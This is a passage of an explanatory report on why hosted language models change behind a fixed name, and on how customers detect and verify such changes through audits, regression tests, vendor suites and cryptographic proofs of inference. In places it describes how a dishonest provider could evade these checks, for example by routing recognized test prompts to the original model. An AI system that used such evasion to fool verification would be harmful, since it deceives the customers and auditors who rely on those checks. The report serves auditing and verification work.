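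Providers also differ in ways that these tests don't measure. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service that chooses between providers. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own. Speed, maximum input length and error handling varied much more. When a request failed, some providers returned an empty message marked as a success, which a user could easily mistake for a refusal or a lazy answer.

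Some providers also accepted shorter inputs than others, so a model could handle long contracts well with one provider and not at all with another. Li and colleagues did not test whether the weights were the same. Several of them work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that the choice of provider matters, but others can easily check the differences in speed and input length.

These differences can look like drift when a service switches a customer between providers. In Li and colleagues' data, 77.1% of the default routing settings favoured speed or throughput. If the fastest provider in the morning is not the fastest in the afternoon, the customer gets answers from two different systems under one model name, although neither provider has changed anything.

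### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that the distribution of answers has changed, but not why. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a test to check resellers of access to language models. It consists of five simple multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times, and costs at most five cents per audit. The test detected most substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but small changes in settings could also trigger it when the model was the same. Miao and colleagues conclude that such a test alone cannot distinguish a different model from a hidden prompt, an added search tool or another change in the serving system.

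An alarm also doesn't show that anyone would notice the change. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the differences between their scores on programming problems. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using a cheap, sensitive test to decide when to run a more expensive one. A benchmark can measure whether an ability has suffered once a tester knows which two periods to compare.

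A change that affects only some requests is harder to find. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) analyses a provider that sends a share ε of requests to a different version. If that version gives itself away in a share *q* of its answers, the number of requests needed to catch it with a probability of 1 − δ is

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

With a well-chosen prompt, 42% of the answers from a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model looked suspicious. If that version handled one request in ten, about 72 requests would give a 95% chance of catching it. With a less varied prompt, only 6% of its answers looked suspicious, barely more than the 5% of genuine answers that did.

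In early August 2025, Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if the affected answers had been as recognizable as those of the 4-bit Qwen model with the better prompt, an outsider would have needed about 900 requests to detect the problem. The real number would be higher, because the formula counts every suspicious answer as proof. Anthropic's sticky routing would also have kept a tester who stayed in one conversation on the same kind of server.

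Some changes don't appear in the first token. For instance, a provider could make the model more likely to stop early, which would shorten its answers but leave their opening words the same. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognize the test prompts and send them to the original model. Bruckner's questions are harder to recognize than a fixed code word, because a tester can keep rephrasing them and ordinary users ask similar things.

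The largest gap in the evidence is that nearly all these tests use the API, whereas most people use a chat app. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app between March and May 2026. They tested seven versions of these products on nine benchmarks, with memory switched off, and sent each question through the API and the app within seconds of each other.

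The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the apps on average, and its answers were slightly more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in the API. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding leaked or published system prompts to the API requests and varying the temperature and reasoning effort, but this did not reliably close the gap. They could match each app only to the closest model name in the API, so some of the gap may come from different weights.

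An API endpoint can therefore pass every test even if the app has changed. Wang and colleagues published a tool for monitoring the apps directly, but apps accept questions much more slowly than an API. To stay within the providers' limits, the researchers sent no more than 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, running a benchmark of 3,750 questions once would take more than three days.

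## What keeps behaviour stable, and what does it cost?

Customers who want a model to stay the same can request a snapshot instead of an alias. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends this, together with customers' own tests, as the best way to get consistent behaviour. A snapshot normally fixes the weights, but the provider can still change the hardware, serving software and filters. The provider usually withdraws the snapshot after one to two and a half years.

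### What a snapshot leaves open

According to Anthropic, if a Claude model under a fixed name suddenly behaves differently, the most likely cause is an update to the infrastructure around it. Customers can rarely confirm this. OpenAI (2023) described a partial remedy, a code in the API's response that identified the server configuration. Customers could see from a new code that something had changed, but not what.

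Providers can also remove settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects requests that set a temperature. A company that runs an older Claude model at temperature zero must stay on an earlier API version or accept more varied answers from the same weights.

The table shows how long some snapshots have lasted, counting from the date in their names.

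| Snapshot | Shutdown | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 2 months |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and sets the earliest retirement date for its newest models a year after release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its list doesn't include a reason for the shorter period.

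Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are still studying, and it has committed to preserving the weights. OpenAI wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler, according to an email quoted in *Deprecation notice*. Either way, a customer who uses snapshots avoids many small changes but gets one large change on an announced date.

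### Testing for regressions

A regression test checks whether a new version still does what the old one did. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the consulting firm Thoughtworks, advises companies to keep a history of every prompt, maintain their test cases as carefully as their code, and rerun them continuously. Testing only before each release would miss any changes the provider makes to the model between releases.

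Suppose a company's app reviews business plans. One test asks for figures from the plans, such as the month the business would break even. A second test uses 50 plans, each with a serious planted flaw, such as a loan the business could never repay. The app reviews each of these plans eight times, and the testers count how many of the 400 reviews mention the flaw in the first paragraph.

| Version of the app | Figures correct | Reviews that mention the flaw early |
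|---|---|---|
| January (reference) | 94% | 320 (80%) |
| March | 94% | 308 (77%) |
| May | 95% | 284 (71%) |

The accuracy score doesn't detect the change in tone, because a flattering review can still get every figure right. The second test detects it, but only if the testers compare May with January. The 3-point drop from January to March could easily be chance, and the 6-point drop from March to May falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. The full 9-point drop from January to May would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand. Repeating the reviews also matters, because with only one per plan, even a 16-point drop could have been chance.

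The reference may no longer be available when the company needs it, so the testers should save several hundred of its answers along with the prompt and settings. If a language model judges the reviews, it can drift too, but the testers can guard against this by having the same judge grade the old and new answers on the same day. Keeping prompts and tests outside the provider's platform is also safer. OpenAI, for example, scheduled both its storage for reusable prompts and its evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November 2026.

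When a provider retires a snapshot, a company using it may want to rewrite its prompt for the new model. If the company changes the model and the prompt at once and the results get worse, it won't know which change was responsible. Testing each model with each prompt gives four results that separate the two effects and show whether they interact. The company has to run these tests before the old model shuts down.

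### Test suites for other companies' servers

A regression test shows whether an endpoint has changed since the customer began using it, but not whether it was faulty from the start. Willison argued in August 2025 that open models need a conformance suite, a standard set of tests for every company that hosts them. Even knowing a host's numerical format isn't always enough to predict how well the model will perform there.

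Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, built such a suite for tool calls, the structured commands with which a model runs a search or another program. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. It first checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{requests on which both call a tool}}{\text{tool calls by the provider} + \text{tool calls by Moonshot}}$$

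Sampling is random, so even Moonshot's API agreed with itself only 84% of the time on average. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80%. The suite also checks whether each call has the required format. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 in November 2025:

| Provider or software | Tool calls | Correct format | Agreement with Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | – |
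| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 50.6% |

The formula implies that Nebius's endpoint called a tool on only about 485 of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot's did. A user would often have seen the model talk about a task instead of doing it.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how such failures can arise with the right weights. In the first run, only 218 tool calls succeeded. The software was leaving out a marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. It also inserted stray code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty, and it rejected some usable tool calls because their labels had an unexpected format. After changes to the template that arranges the prompt, about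 1,000 calls succeeded.

Another 318 still failed, partly because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents this by blocking any token that doesn't fit the available tools, so its perfect format score reflects this safeguard as well as the model. Several hosts scored 72–73%, close to vLLM's result, and may have lacked such a safeguard.

Half of the suite's test requests are public, so a provider could tune its system to them. Moonshot also has a conflict of interest, because it sells access to the model in competition with the companies it tests. Its newer suite, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, covers more. Its six tests include a five-minute check of image input and a set of mathematics problems whose long answers reveal cache faults and damage from quantization. The whole suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs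 each, or 240 GPU-hours, which is practical before a launch but too slow for every small software update. Other developers have published similar suites, such as MiniMax's, which has 102 test cases according to EvalScope.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, runs its own copy of a model's official weights as a reference and compares providers' endpoints with it. On one set of tool-calling questions, some endpoints for the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. The GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest limits cut off the model's reasoning, so they scored half the reference or less on difficult science questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. The firm dates each result but repeats the tests only periodically, so a result may not reflect later changes to an endpoint.

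### Checking that an answer came from the stated weights

A dishonest provider could recognize a suite's questions, so other methods check the answers that customers actually receive.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced Token-DiFR, a method that relies on how most serving software picks a token. The software adds a random number *g* to each token's logit *ℓ*, scaled by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A checker who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the model should have chosen.

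In the business plan example, "promising", "sound" and "risky" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the seed gives −0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. The totals are 1.7, 1.9 and 0.2, so an honest server answers "sound". If a quantized copy lowers the logit of "sound" to 0.7, its total falls to 1.6 and the server answers "promising". The checker then records how far the provider's token *t* falls short of the expected token *e*:

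$$\delta = (\ell_e + T g_e) - (\ell_t + T g_t) = 1.9 - 1.7 = 0.2$$

Ordinary rounding can cause one such mismatch, so the checker averages δ over many tokens and compares it with the average from honest servers. More than 98% of tokens normally match exactly. The check takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. At temperature zero it doesn't need a seed, so customers can already use it on any open model whose host allows that setting. Small changes are harder to detect when honest providers use different chips. For one Qwen model, the method had trouble distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

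TOPLOC, an earlier method, checks the calculation inside the model. The provider sends a compressed record of the 128 largest values in the last layer, and the checker runs the same text through the model and compares the results. Karvonen and colleagues object that this record doesn't show how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write any text it liked, run it through the right model afterwards and pass the test. Their own variant, Activation-DiFR, has the same limit but needs less data.

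All three methods require the weights, which customers of GPT-6 or Claude don't have. A developer could use the methods internally or let a trusted auditor do so. Token-DiFR also detects sampling errors and simulated bugs, so it might have caught Anthropic's 2025 sampling fault on the servers that customers used.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider doesn't have to share its weights. It publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to particular weights without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that an answer came from those weights. These proofs are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation that proving a 2,000-token answer from an older model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days.

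| Method | What the checker needs | Cost to the provider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, prompt, seed | None | Detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999) |
| TOPLOC | Weights, prompt | Roughly 5–20 bytes per token | Misses small changes such as quantization, according to Karvonen and colleagues |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights, prompt | 25–75% less data than earlier methods | Detects 4-bit weights within 2 tokens (AUC above 0.999) |
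| zkLLM, 7 billion weights | Commitment and proof | 388 seconds of proving | Checker verifies the proof in 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next, 0.6 billion weights | Commitment and proof | 450 seconds of GPU time | Checker verifies the proof in 0.01 seconds |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the source of the zkLLM figures, proposes a much faster alternative. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small selection of them. The proof is several megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it reveals some of the weights. Its security also depends on the assumption that different models produce distinguishable values, which is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee.

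Most zero-knowledge systems also prove a different calculation from the one the server runs. They work with whole numbers, so they use an integer version of the model, whose answers can differ from the original's. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which extends sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion weights, the two versions agreed on the most likely token at only about 85% of positions.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead checks the model's normal arithmetic, allowing for a limited amount of rounding error. The commitment covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. After the server has answered, the proof checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, each sample has at least a 50% chance of revealing the error, so the probability that 51 samples all miss it is at most 2<sup>−51</sup>. A provider that tried to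 pass off such a calculation a billion times would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding even once.

At this setting, though, a provider could falsify just under half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples and increases the work of proving by about as much. The first version excludes external classifiers, so a safety filter could change without affecting the proof. Song has produced only partial proofs for larger models. The method isn't ready for a service with millions of users, but it shows that a company could in principle prove which model it served while keeping the model secret.

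### What companies disclose

Most customers still depend on what the provider tells them, and the level of detail varies even within one company. When OpenAI fixed the image-encoding error in September 2026, its changelog identified the affected models and described the fault. But its four entries for chat-latest between June and November don't describe how the model's behaviour changed. A developer whose app became more talkative in October could match the change to an entry by date, but couldn't confirm the cause from the changelog.

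Published system prompts fill part of this gap. With the published versions for Claude Haiku 4.5, users can trace a new refusal to a particular rule, but the Grok incidents showed that a public collection can omit text the model receives. A useful record would also include changes to filters, default settings and serving software. For filters, it would need to give only the date and the kind of request affected, not the exact thresholds.

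### Safety evaluations after a change

A safety evaluation measures one configuration. If testers get no harmful answers in 3,000 attempts, they can be 95% confident that the rate for such attempts is below 0.1%, but only with the weights, prompt, filters and numerical format they tested. In Xu and colleagues' tests, using a different 8-bit format for the stored context weakened a Qwen model's refusals. More reasoning time or a new tool can also let a model with the same weights do things it couldn't do during the evaluation.

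This matters especially for open models, because the developer usually tests the model in its own configuration and other companies then run it in theirs. Neither Moonshot's suites nor Artificial Analysis's index tests refusals, so a host could pass both with weaker safeguards than the developer reported.

Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators assess a model at the start and then assume that the API keeps serving it. Recent rules partly address this. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification. Instead, developers above that revenue level must explain in their published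 safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies, and a developer could reasonably conclude that a more flattering tone doesn't.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to update their safety report if a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The code's examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

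These reports go to the EU's AI Office, so customers may never see them. The code also focuses on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A change that makes a chatbot less thorough, or less accurate at reading contracts, could fall outside both SB 53 and the code's safety rules, even if it disrupted thousands of businesses.

### The price of a fixed system

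Providers could promise more than they do now, such as freezing the filters and serving software along with the weights, but this would slow down security fixes. If customers had been entitled to keep Claude Fable 5's original filter for a year, the weakness that Amazon's researchers found would have remained in the filter those customers used, and attackers could have signed up to exploit it.

A freeze would also preserve ordinary faults. Most customers would have wanted OpenAI's fix for the image-encoding error at once, though anyone who had tuned an app to the faulty behaviour had to retest the app. The provider could offer the corrected version under a new name and keep the old one for a while, but it would then have to run both.

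Running old versions is expensive because a large model occupies many chips however few people use it. If a model needs 16 chips to run but its remaining customers need only one chip's capacity, the provider is paying for 15 chips that it could use for something else. OpenAI sometimes lets customers keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, so those who value the old version most bear the cost. Freezing the hardware and numerical format too would prevent the provider from moving to cheaper chips. Making answers repeatable would add a few per cent to the cost, even with the fastest recent methods.

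Each additional version also needs its own security fixes, tests and support staff, which leaves developers less time to improve their products. For a chat app, where people mostly want the best current answer, freezing the model for a long time would probably do more harm than good. A hospital that has tested a model on thousands of its own cases has stronger reasons to pay for a frozen version. It would still need to rerun those tests regularly, because the provider can change the filters and serving software around the fixed weights.
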